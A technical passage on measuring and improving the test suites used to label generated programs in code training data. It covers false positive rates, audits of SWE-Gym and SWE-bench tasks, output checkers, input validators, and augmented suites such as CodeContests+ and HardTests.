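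The fall from 62% to 4% therefore reflects both better tests and the removal of badly tested problems. With 50 programs in each sample, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 48–74% and 1–13%, so the improvement is clear but the final rate is uncertain. The starting rate was high partly because the model drew a million samples per problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass. Even after the changes, 42% of the programs were correct but too slow.

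Wang and colleagues later wrote programs to check whether each generated test input in CodeContests obeyed the rules of its problem. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests did. Thirty correct solutions can evidently give the same output for an input that the problem does not allow. Other correct programs may fail on such an input, so a low false positive rate is weak evidence that the tests are good unless correct programs also pass them.

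Reading a program can reveal a bug that no existing test would trigger, and a reader can recognize a slow algorithm without running it. But readers overlook subtle bugs, and few people can read enough competition programs to estimate a rate for each problem, so in practice the method gives one rate for a whole dataset.

### Running programs already known to be wrong

Competition sites have large archives of rejected submissions. The share of these that pass a test suite is the suite's false positive rate. To evaluate CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions per problem and kept the 10,166 problems that had at least ten of each. This left 1.72 million submissions, and testing them took more than 300 million program runs.

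The false positive rate for an individual problem is still very uncertain. If none of 100 wrong submissions passes, the true rate could be about 3% (the 95% upper confidence limit). If none of ten passes, it could be as high as 26%.

The result also depends on which wrong programs one runs. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* reports that, in a comparison on 100 problems, tests from one generation method caught nearly 100% of all the collected wrong programs but just over half of a smaller set selected to avoid repeated failure patterns. A pipeline that builds preference pairs needs wrong programs that contain the mistakes its own model makes, in the same proportions. Neither set matches that mix, because the full collection gives most weight to the mistakes contestants make most often, and the selected set gives rare and common mistakes equal weight.

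If only human submissions are available, it helps to know how subtle their bugs are. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) describes a set of 100,000 wrong Codeforces submissions, 200 for each problem. Codeforces reports which test each submission failed, and later tests generally catch subtler bugs, so the set can be divided into easy, medium and hard cases. A suite that catches only the easy ones will probably miss many of a strong model's errors.

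*AetherCode* (2025) describes a suite that passes all the correct submissions its developers collected and rejects all the wrong ones they collected. This is a good sign, but not evidence of a zero false positive rate. If developers add tests until every collected wrong program fails, they need a separate set of wrong programs to estimate how many others will pass.

### Running a much stronger suite

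A third method is to run the model's own programs on a larger test suite and treat the suite's pass/fail results as correct. EvalPlus did this for HumanEval in 2023. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs per task, and a program altered these to produce roughly 1,000 more. A reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

The table shows the results when each model wrote one program for each of the 164 tasks. The first two columns of figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from those columns.

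| Model | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests | False discovery rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% | 27% |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 18% | 16% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 14% | 7% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 19% | 8% |

The false discovery rates are fairly similar, but the false positive rates range from 7% to 51% on the same suite. The weaker models presumably made many obvious mistakes, which even a few tests catch, while more of GPT-4's mistakes were subtle. These models are now obsolete, but a developer who reuses a false positive rate measured on an older model's programs can still greatly underestimate the rate for a better model.

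*OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' scores change as tests are added. It used 232 problems from China's national informatics olympiad and a worldwide university contest, with an average of about 32 official tests each. The scores of all the models compared fell as tests were added, including those of reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra tests can never raise a score, so the useful measure is how steeply it falls near the end. A steep fall there suggests that further tests would catch more wrong programs. A flat curve is weaker evidence that few wrong programs remain, because the last tests may repeat earlier ones.

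The stronger suite can also miss bugs, in which case this method underestimates the errors. The suite can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions (11%), including one that rejected December 31 as a date, and had to rewrite them. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 tasks in the extended version of MBPP where every program that passed the original tests failed the new ones, regardless of which model wrote it. The cause was mostly a fault in how the extended version compared large numbers, so they excluded these tasks. Otherwise they would have counted correct programs as false positives.

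### Searching for an input that breaks the program

One can search for an input on which a passing program and a trusted solution give different outputs, rather than run a fixed suite. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents for this search in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*. Each agent received a problem statement and one correct solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs meant to make wrong programs fail. It did not see the official tests or the programs being checked.

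The researchers ran these inputs on 20,375 accepted submissions to 106 problems from the competition site AtCoder. Inputs from one agent, Codex, exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and inputs from five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%). These percentages are false discovery rates for human-written programs and expert-written test suites. For comparison, an audit of SWE-Gym found that about a quarter of passing patches were wrong.

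A difference in output does not prove that a program is wrong. Codex's inputs at first produced 729 repeatable failures, but the researchers withdrew 140 of them. In 125 cases, nearly all from one problem, the eight reference solutions that set the expected output disagreed with most other accepted programs. The other 15 came from rounding. Inputs that the problem did not allow were a bigger source of error. Across the five agents, the researchers discarded 1,094 submissions that had failed only on such inputs. Counting these would have more than doubled the total.

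Even after these checks, the count is a lower limit. The best single agent found only 597 of the 906 wrong submissions, so the group must have missed some too. The count also excludes programs that were merely too slow. The agents' inputs work best alongside an existing suite, because among submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 1,136 that Codex's inputs did not.

### Why repeated sampling selects wrong programs

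In the EvalPlus table, the weaker models' false discovery rates are at most slightly higher than GPT-4's. Each model wrote only one program per task, so the rate excludes tasks on which that program failed. The gap that Stroebl and colleagues found between weak and strong models appears when a model keeps writing programs until one passes, because the rate then eventually includes a passing program for every task, even those the model can hardly solve.

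The false discovery rate rises with the number of attempts, although each attempt on a given task is as likely to succeed as the last. The easy tasks soon produce a passing program and drop out, leaving mostly hard tasks, where few programs are correct. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58% of tasks as easy and 42% as hard. With these shares and the solve rates given earlier (0.87 and 0.13), their model implies the following false discovery rates:

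| Attempt on which a program first passes | Share of those programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| First | 16% |
| Second | 42% |
| Third | 58% |
| Much later | 63% |

If the model makes one attempt per task, 16% of the passing programs are wrong. The share rises to 28% if it keeps trying until every task has a passing program. A pipeline that samples many programs per problem and keeps one that passes does nearly the same thing, so a similar share of its chosen programs would be wrong.

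When Stroebl and colleagues asked for a particular naming style, comments or shorter lines, the false positives followed the instructions less often than correct programs did, for every model. Training on false positives as chosen examples could therefore encourage poor style as well as bugs.

### What to record for each problem

Most of this evidence is easy to collect while building the dataset and hard to reconstruct afterwards. Before making any pairs, it is worth storing the following for each problem:

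| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Number of tests, and the largest input compared with the limit in the problem statement | Shows whether a slow program is likely to fail |
| Number of programs sampled and number that passed | Identifies problems where passing programs are rare and therefore suspect |
| Number of known wrong programs run, who or what wrote them, and how many passed | Estimates the false positive rate |
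| Number of passing programs checked further, by which method, and how many were wrong | Estimates the false discovery rate |
| Number of programs that still pass after a quarter, half and all of the tests, in random order | Shows whether the last tests still catch wrong programs |
| Every legal input that broke a passing program | Supplies a new test |

Counts are more useful than percentages, because "none of 10" and "none of 400" are both 0%. The difference matters most on hard problems. In the earlier example with a 2% solve rate, the false positive rate had to be about 0.8% for 70% of the passing programs to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that a suite is that good would require running about 370 wrong programs and having all of them fail. Few problems have that many suitable programs, so developers usually have to combine results from similar problems, and the estimate for any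 single hard problem remains rough.

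## Finding tests that reject correct programs

Rerunning the tests can expose a false negative caused by a flaky test or a busy machine. But some tests reject the same correct programs every time because they check for something the task doesn't require.

### One stored answer for several valid ones

Suppose a problem asks for an order in which to do three jobs, and job A must come before B and C. The orders A, B, C and A, C, B are both correct. If the test stores only the first order and compares text, it rejects every program that prints the second. Storing all valid orders is rarely practical, since *n* jobs can have up to *n*! of them.

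Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems accept more than one answer. APPS, TACO and the original CodeContests lack special code for judging such problems. Some of the solutions in APPS and CodeContests fail their own tests. According to *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators* (2023), this happens more often because the problem has a second valid answer than because the program is wrong.

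Brown and colleagues ran the solutions listed as correct for 122 CodeContests problems on each problem's own tests. For 35 of the problems (29%), at least one solution failed. They found some problems with several valid answers, and also some malformed inputs, such as a zero where the problem statement specifies a positive integer.

Li and colleagues required 30 correct solutions to agree on the answer for each generated input, but other answers may also be valid. The 30 programs may all print the same answer because, for example, they all process the jobs in numerical order. A program that processes them in reverse order and prints a different valid answer would then fail.

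Wang and colleagues checked 10,166 CodeContests problems. On over 4,000 of them, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions as well as at least 90% of the wrong ones.

Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, and the suite passes 10% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. By the earlier formulas, 48% of the failing programs are correct. Only 43% of the pairs are in the right order, 8% are reversed, and 40% consist of two correct programs, one of which happened to print the stored answer.

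### Requirements that the task leaves out

Tests in repository tasks have a different weakness. Developers wrote them to check one particular change, so they may depend on details that appear only in that change. The makers of these tasks usually start from an issue, in which someone reports a bug or requests a feature, and the pull request that resolved it, which contains new code and tests. The model sees the issue but not the tests, and must write a patch (a change to the code) that passes them.

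The examples below come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), from Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, and from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*

| Project | What the issue asks for | What the tests also require |
|---|---|---|
| pylint | Show Python type hints in diagrams | A function with the exact name `get_annotation` |
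| astropy | An error that tells the user which columns are missing | One exact wording of the error |
| sympy | A missing root in a modular equation | Fixes for two other issues |
| moto | Paged results from one function | Paged results from a second function |

Wang, Xu and He had two annotators label all 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym. The annotators found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 44.3% of the tasks. In 15.9% of the tasks, the tests required an exact value, such as an error message, that the issue did not give. In 17.6%, the pull request did more than the issue asked.

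Human screening helps but misses many flawed tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described overly specific tests in 2024, and three engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI chose the 500 in the benchmark. In 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers review 138 of those tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced particular implementation details, and in 18.8%, they checked functions that the task did not mention.

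Such counts depend heavily on the definition. The 35.5% is about 49 tasks, whereas Wang, Xu and He found only one task in the whole benchmark with an unstated exact value. Their category covers fixed values such as messages and numbers, so it leaves out many other implementation details.

### Running other correct solutions

Running the reference solution is a poor way to find tests that reject correct programs. The reference often produced the stored answers, and most collections of repository tasks include a task only if its reference passes. The reference therefore passes even if every other correct program fails.

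Several independent correct solutions are much more informative than one. If a test rejects 20% of correct programs, ten such solutions have an 89% chance of exposing it. If it rejects 5%, the chance is only 40%, and it takes 59 solutions to reach 95%. Real solutions are written in similar ways, so these numbers are optimistic.

The outputs on the failing test usually point to the cause:

| What the correct solutions do | Likely cause | Repair |
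|---|---|---|
| Print different answers that all satisfy the problem | Several valid outputs | Write an output checker |
| Print the same answer, which differs from the stored one | Wrong stored answer | Replace it after checking by hand |
| Differ only in spacing, capitals or the last decimals | Comparison too strict | Compare numbers or words instead of text |
| Crash or disagree, and the input breaks the stated limits | Malformed input | Delete the test |

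If only one of many solutions fails a test, the problem may be with the solution. Some solutions in APPS and CodeContests are incorrect or written in the wrong programming language.

Tests that a script has extracted from problem statements are also worth checking. In *Dr. Boot*, van der Vleuten (2023) ran the first stored solution for each APPS training problem. These solutions passed the hidden tests on 93% of problems but the extracted example tests on only 61%. For some problems, no program could have passed the extracted tests.

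### Output checkers

An output checker is a small program that decides whether an answer is valid. It receives the input, the program's output and the reference answer. For the ordering problem, it would work like this:

1. Read the jobs and the rules about their order from the input.
2. Check that the output lists every job exactly once.
3. For each rule, check that the earlier job comes before the later one.
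4. Accept the output if all these checks succeed, whether or not it matches the stored answer.

If a problem asks for a shortest route, the checker must also compare the length of the proposed route with that of the reference.

A simpler checker is enough for most problems. Wang and colleagues use ready-made checkers for integers, decimal numbers within a set tolerance, "yes" and "no" in any capitalization, and words separated by any amount of space. A language model reads the problem and selects one of these, or writes a new checker if several answers are valid. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) uses a prompt with similar criteria for when a problem needs its own checker, and a second prompt to have a model review the result.

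Checkers also have bugs. Wang and colleagues found that the model's mistakes were mostly on problems with several valid answers, where the checker rejected correct outputs more often than it accepted wrong ones. They tested each checker by giving it the sample output from the problem statement as both the program's output and the reference answer. This test catches checkers that crash, but it misses checkers that accept only the stored answer, because even a plain text comparison would pass.

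A better test is to run the checker on the outputs of many correct solutions, especially outputs that differ from each other. *CodeHacker* (2026) prompts a model to construct both an invalid output that the checker accepts and a valid one that it rejects.

The other option is to drop every problem that needs a special checker, as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* does. This is reasonable for a small evaluation set, but in a training set it could remove about a quarter of the Codeforces problems, including most of those in which the program must construct something.

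### Tasks that strong models never solve

Repository tasks seldom have a second human solution to run, but looking at where strong models fail is a useful substitute. Wang, Xu and He compared their labels for SWE-bench Verified with the results of 131 AI systems. They had found a mismatch between issue and pull request in 14 of the 34 tasks that no system had solved (41.2%), compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 systems had solved.

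A long run of failures is a reason to read the tests, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong, because some tasks are hard. The failures are more suspicious if independent solutions all fail the same assertion (a single check within a test) and pass everything else.

Tests can reject correct programs even if a model passes them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly specify, and the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

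### The SWE-Gym audit

In November 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues published the most detailed audit of a training set. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to judge each assertion in the SWE-Gym tests that a fix must make pass. They gave the models the issue, the test, the reference fix and the relevant code, but not how often the task had been solved.

If either family flagged an assertion as possibly rejecting a correct fix, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected an alternative that its own family judged to be a reasonable reading of the issue. In 374 tasks, mostly ones where the families disagreed or were unsure, each family reviewed the other's fix and the two debated. This cleared 171 of those tasks.

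Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. Both families confirmed 963 of these, and only one family confirmed the other 128. About half involved behavior that the issue did not request. Unstated interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but deciding whether the fix is reasonable takes judgment. Two of the researchers therefore labeled a sample without seeing the models' labels. They agreed that 33 of 45 flagged assertions depended on something that neither the issue nor the repository specified. Among 30 assertions that the models had not flagged, one researcher found three such cases and the other found one. The 55% figure may therefore be somewhat too high, but the problem is still common.

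The errors were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. The researchers drew eight patches per task from Qwen3.5-9B. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of the tasks the model never solved had a flawed test, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. The contrast also held under *PAIChecker*'s human labels, with rates of 61% and 21%.

Where possible, the researchers repaired a task by adding the missing requirement to the issue. One moto task required an exact error message. After they added a sentence with the message, the model solved the task in seven of eight attempts, up from none. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all the checks, and the researchers removed the tasks whose repairs failed. The final collection has 1,087 tasks.

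They also looked for wrong patches that pass. They counted a patch as wrong only if both families labeled it incorrect and a script showed that it had broken something, by giving the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patch. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 26.1% were wrong by this rule, with rates between 19% and 36% across difficulty levels. Another 37.3% remained undecided, partly because the rule misses incomplete fixes.

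### Training on the audited tasks

The researchers then trained the 9B model with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. The model attempts each task several times (eight in this case), and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that task.

Each training set had 512 tasks. The original and audited sets had the same share of never-solved tasks (15%) and nearly the same average solve rate. The third set was the original with its never-solved tasks replaced by ones the model sometimes solved. The fourth was the audited set with added tests to reject wrong patches. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved a task on each of two separate benchmarks, as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs with different random seeds.

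| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 |
| Audited, with new tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 |

Runs using the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than runs using the original tasks. On each benchmark, some audited and original runs had overlapping scores, but every audited run had a larger average gain across both benchmarks than every original run. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of removing flawed tasks and replacing them.

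Dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. On average, the reduced set did slightly worse than the original set, but only because of one poor run. Without that run, it did slightly better. The audited set stayed ahead of the reduced set on average no matter which single run was left out.

The new tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. Training with them changed the benchmark scores by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The model also barely adapted to them, passing them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often, in the two runs compared, than a model trained without them.

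This is weak evidence that wrong passing patches are harmless. The benchmarks' own tests accept some wrong patches, as the researchers point out, so the scores cannot show whether the model writes fewer of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken, some because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used a later revision of the benchmark but acknowledge that errors may remain.

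The study was also limited to one base model, one agent setup, one training method, one source of tasks and 80 training steps. The audited set contained never-solved tasks that the model could learn to solve, so the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from these tasks and how much from having fewer flawed tests.

### Why pass rates miss the errors

The original training set had 142 tasks with a test that rejects correct fixes. The model never solved 57 of them, and these almost never affected training because all eight attempts usually scored zero. The model sometimes solved the other 85. They made up 16.6% of the tasks and 19.5% of the groups with mixed scores, the only groups GRPO learns from.

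Dropping the never-solved tasks removes 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups that come from flawed tasks. In the training runs with this filter, flawed tasks still supplied 19.9% of all mixed groups.

One pandas task required a warning when someone uses an outdated kind of input, but the issue did not specify the wording. All eight patches in one group added a warning. The two that passed used the same sentence as the real project, and four others failed only because their wording differed. Training then favored the project's wording over equally good alternatives.

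### What this implies for preference pairs

The audit did not use DPO, so the following is an inference from reinforcement learning. A task that no sample solves yields no pair, so building pairs already removes never-solved tasks. The remaining harmful errors are in tasks that the model sometimes solves.

In the original set, 85 of the 435 sometimes-solved tasks (20%) had a flawed test. On 20 such tasks, the researchers could switch off every suspect assertion, and 30% of the failing patches then passed. If a pipeline took one pair from every sometimes-solved task, about 6% of its rejected patches would have failed only because of a suspect assertion, and some of those are presumably wrong in other ways. About a quarter of passing patches are wrong, so errors would still be several times as common among the chosen patches as among the rejected ones.

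The smaller number may understate the harm, because these errors are systematic. The passing and failing patches in the pandas group can form 12 pairs. In eight of them, the rejected patch failed only because of its wording. Drawing more samples would produce more pairs with the same bias.

A pipeline can look for tests that reject correct programs by recording which assertions each failing program fails. If several programs for a task fail the same assertion and pass all the others, someone should compare that assertion with the task statement before using any of those programs as a rejected example. If the statement does not support the assertion, the safest choice is to drop the task.

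Another choice is to add the missing requirement to the statement. The failing programs are then wrong for the new task, so the old labels become valid. Sampling new programs is still better, since the old ones came from a model that had not seen the requirement.

The full audit cost at least $1.30 per task. A single rating made without running any code might be a cheaper substitute, because it matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT. Nobody has yet tested whether training on tasks selected this way gives the same gain.

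## Adding tests to existing problems

A test suite that passes too many wrong programs needs more tests, and a language model can write them cheaply. He et al. paid about $0.23 per problem to generate tests with GPT-4o. But an added test can also reject correct programs, so most of the work is checking the new tests.

Four projects have built such augmented suites for competition problems. Wang and colleagues replaced the tests of CodeContests to make CodeContests+. HardTests, which He and colleagues built with HARDTESTGEN, covers 26,600 problems from 13 competition sites. For *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model revise its tests after seeing how known programs did on them. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) made RobustTests by extending CodeContests+ with tests aimed at particular faulty programs, as described in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis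 and Dense Reward Shaping*. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed rules for discarding bad tests, because the team needed reliable tests to train models to write faster programs.

### Writing the inputs

A model that writes test inputs directly can only produce small ones, so most of these projects have it write a generator, a program that prints an input. For CodeContests+, the model lists the problem's constraints and the mistakes contestants are likely to make. It then writes a generator with adjustable settings, such as the size of a graph, and about 20 commands that run it with different settings. The command's text determines the random seed, so the same command gives the same test on any machine. Adding a meaningless label to the command changes the seed and gives a new test. Wang and colleagues ran each command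 between one and five times, which produced 25 to 98 tests per problem.

HardTests combines several kinds of input:

- Ten small inputs that the model writes directly.
- Twenty random inputs from a generator that respects the stated ranges.
- For problems with only a few possible answers, ten inputs for each answer instead of the random ones, which might nearly all have the same answer.
- Inputs that target likely mistakes. The model describes some flawed programs, such as a brute-force search, and writes a generator for each situation in which one of them would fail or run too long.

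He et al. measured what each kind of test input adds, using programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. With only the small inputs, 42% of the programs that passed were correct. Adding the random and per-answer inputs raised this to 65%, and adding the targeted ones raised it to 79%. The TPR fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.7%.

RobustTests starts from faulty programs. A model writes wrong solutions with subtle bugs, and the pipeline keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. The model then uses these programs to write tests that each make at least one of them fail. Since the existing tests already reject every program in this pool, it can't contain a real false positive. The new tests can still catch related bugs that the existing ones miss, but a pipeline could reduce false positives more directly by targeting wrong programs that pass every existing test.

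In CodeContests-O, GPT-5 writes a test generator and the commands to run it, and the pipeline runs the resulting tests on known correct and known wrong submissions. The pipeline then sends GPT-5 any error messages and a list of the correct submissions that failed and the wrong ones that passed, and GPT-5 edits the generator and commands. The loop stops when the tests accept at least 95% of correct submissions and reject at least 90% of wrong ones, or after three rounds.

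### Checking that the inputs are legal

A validator is a program that checks an input against the problem's constraints. For the job-ordering problem, it would check that the rules contain no cycle, since a cycle would make a valid order impossible. In CodeContests+, the validator reports which constraint an input violates and, where possible, on which line. The model uses this report to correct its generator, repeating the process until every input passes.

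The validator may be wrong. Wang and colleagues run each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which exposes those that crash or reject legal inputs. They have no automatic way to find a validator that leaves out a constraint.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from RobustTests in which the input describes a tree and, for each vertex, the sum of its distances to all the others. The program must find the edge lengths, which the problem statement guarantees are positive integers. The validator checked that the graph was a tree and that the sums were in range, but not that valid edge lengths existed. It therefore accepted a chain of eight vertices whose first edge would need length 2/3. The trusted solution printed 0 for that edge, presumably because it rounds down, and the test rejected correct programs written by Qwen3-32B.

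Such gaps are common. The validators for RobustTests rejected about 30% of the raw tests, but when the researchers inspected the accepted tests by hand, they found that about 10% were invalid. If these were spread randomly, a suite of 40 tests would contain four on average, and about one suite in 70 would contain none. Invalid tests probably cluster in problems whose validator misses a constraint, so many suites may have none while others reject most correct programs.

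### Getting the expected outputs

Running a trusted solution on each legal input gives the expected output. CodeContests+ and CodeContests-O use one solution. HardTests runs up to eight human solutions and requires two to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. HardTests leaves out about a third of its collected problems because they had no trusted solution.

Chambon and colleagues use a stricter check. They have a model write ten generators per problem, each producing a batch of 15 inputs. They accept a batch only if at least two human solutions give identical outputs on all 15 inputs. About 73% of the attempts succeeded, and 90% of the problems got at least one accepted batch.

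The problems that get no new tests may be the ones that most need them. In a sample of 50 problems, ten got no new tests, and for four of these the original suite passed between 12% and 61% of the wrong submissions. Dropping such problems is the only safe choice.

Requiring identical outputs is also a poor fit for problems with several valid answers. Chambon and colleagues remove these problems when they find them, while the other projects use output checkers. Cai and colleagues found that adding checkers raised the true positive rate of every suite they compared and slightly lowered the true negative rate.

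### Discarding bad tests

The last step is to run the new tests on submissions already known to be correct or wrong. If a correct submission fails a new test, either the test is bad or the submission has a bug that the old tests missed. Chambon and colleagues use these limits:

| What they measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions that time out on a new test | Remove the test if more than 20% do |
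| Correct solutions that crash or answer wrongly on a new test | Remove the test if more than 40% do |
| New tests removed from one problem | At most 25% for timeouts, then at most 30% of the rest for other failures, worst first |
| Correct solutions that fail the remaining tests | Drop the problem if more than 25% do |
| Correct solutions left | Drop the problem if there are fewer than five |
| Wrong solutions that still pass | Drop the problem if more than 5% do |

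These rules reduced the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061. The researchers calculate the last percentage from all the original wrong solutions, so deleting the ones that pass cannot improve a problem's percentage.

The limits on false negatives are fairly loose, so a suite can fail up to a quarter of the solutions labelled correct and stay in the dataset. The researchers accepted this because stricter limits would mostly keep problems whose old tests were already good, and they did not want to lose difficult problems.

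They also generate a separate set of large inputs to measure speed, and they keep a test in this set even if up to 90% of correct solutions time out on it. If "chosen" means only that a solution is correct, the label should not depend on these tests.

### Real bugs and bad tests

To set the limits, Chambon and colleagues first measured the effect of the new tests without filtering. Of 300 randomly chosen problems, 257 had new tests. On these, the mean false positive rate fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, and the number of problems with a rate above 5% fell from 81 to 27. But the share of correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. The 99.99% figure is so high because the researchers had already removed any "correct" solution that failed the old tests.

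The loss was very uneven. On nearly half of the problems, no correct solution was lost. On 20 problems, the new tests rejected more than half of the solutions labelled correct. The researchers examined some cases by hand, in a smaller sample of 50 problems:

| Problem | Wrong solutions that pass | Correct solutions that pass | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 33% → 0% | 100% → 98% | The three rejected "correct" solutions had bugs |
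| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 93% | The rejected "correct" solutions had bugs |
| 77 | 20% → 3% | 100% → 81% | A hard problem with details the old tests missed |
| 67 | 5% → 0% | 100% → 12% | Inputs so large that correct solutions timed out |
| 97 | 28% → 0% | 100% → 48% | An input that broke the problem's rules |

Judging by the wrong solutions alone would make problems 67 and 97 look like successes.

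The opposite rule, discarding any test that rejects a "correct" solution, would also be a mistake. In Problem 20, the new tests had found real bugs, and removing them would have restored the wrong labels. Comparing which solutions each test rejects can help distinguish faulty tests from buggy solutions. If several different tests reject the same few solutions, those solutions probably share a bug. A single test that rejects many otherwise passing solutions is more suspect.

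### More tests are not always better

Cai and colleagues ran several suites on about 11 million submissions in total:

| Suite | Tests per problem | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests+, each command once | 25 | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| CodeContests+, three times | 62 | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| CodeContests+, five times | 97 | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| HardTests | – | 68.1% | 89.2% |
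| CodeContests-O, before feedback | – | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| CodeContests-O, final | 40 | 89.4% | 90.9% |

The smallest version of CodeContests+ accepts more of the correct submissions and rejects more of the wrong ones than the original CodeContests, with about a quarter as many tests. Running each test-generation command three times instead of once catches another 2.8% of the wrong submissions. Going from three runs to five adds the same number of tests as going from one to three, but catches only another 0.5% of the wrong submissions and rejects another 1.2% of the correct ones.

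Even so, the CodeContests+ suite with 25 tests already rejects 14% of the correct submissions, and the next 72 tests reject only about 2% more, so most of the false negatives do not come from having many tests. The likely causes are faulty validators, checkers or labels, which would affect a problem however many tests it has. This may also explain why Wang and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about large suites. They counted the problems on which both rates are at least 90%, and this number kept growing as they added tests. Extra tests do little harm on a problem with a sound generator, but a smaller group of problems can lower the average.

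The final figures for CodeContests-O are probably somewhat inflated, because Cai and colleagues apparently measured the suite on the same pool of submissions they had used to improve it. The version before feedback avoids this problem. It matches the largest CodeContests+ suite on TNR and beats it by about 2 points on TPR, though this may be partly due to GPT-5.

The 68% TPR for HardTests conflicts with its developers' own measurements. He et al. report 92–96% on programs by three models and 93% on human submissions. The two groups used different problems and submissions, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Anyone who wants to use the suite should first run some correct programs through it.

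He and colleagues did not report a TNR. They give the share of passing programs that are correct, which depends on who wrote the programs:

| Programs written by | TACO tests | CodeContests tests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 61% | 52% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 85% | 93% |
| People | 81% | 78% | 79% |

HardTests does much better than TACO on the small model's programs but slightly worse on human submissions. The researchers attribute the difference to slow programs, which are more common among the models' mistakes.

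Zhang and colleagues give neither rate for RobustTests. They report that its tests scored 7% higher for diversity than those in CodeContests+, but this score doesn't measure whether correct programs pass.

### Does training improve?

All five groups used their tests as the reward in online reinforcement learning. The table compares each augmented suite with a weaker one by the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved in one attempt.

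| Study | Model | Training problems | Tests compared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Part of 10,166 | CodeContests → CodeContests+ | Easy 95.8 → 96.5, medium 78.6 → 81.2, hard 32.9 → 34.0 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | About 5,000 | TACO → HardTests | 37.0 → 39.4 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 11,682 (baseline 13,610) | CodeContests → CodeContests-O | 27.1 → 34.6 |
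| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | About 3,300 | CodeContests+ → RobustTests | 65.4 → 67.8 |
| Chambon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | Original → with added tests | 44.2 → 42.6 |
| Chambon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 | Original → with added tests | 52.7 → 50.7 |
| Chambon and colleagues | CWM 32B | 1,000 | Original → with added tests | 56.4 → 55.3 |

The first four comparisons favour the stronger tests, but each gives a single score per suite, with no measure of variation between training runs. He et al. tested on only 105 problems, so their 2.4-point gain amounts to two or three problems. With ten attempts per problem, the gap was larger, at 64.8% against 57.1%.

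The gain of 7.5 points for CodeContests-O is by far the largest, but an independent comparison found a much smaller benefit. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B separately on CodeContests+ and CodeContests-O, with about 40 tests per problem, and it scored 65.4% and 66.2% respectively. Cai and colleagues found a gap of 5.0 points between the two datasets, using a smaller model. Qwen3-32B started from a much higher score, so it may have had less to gain.

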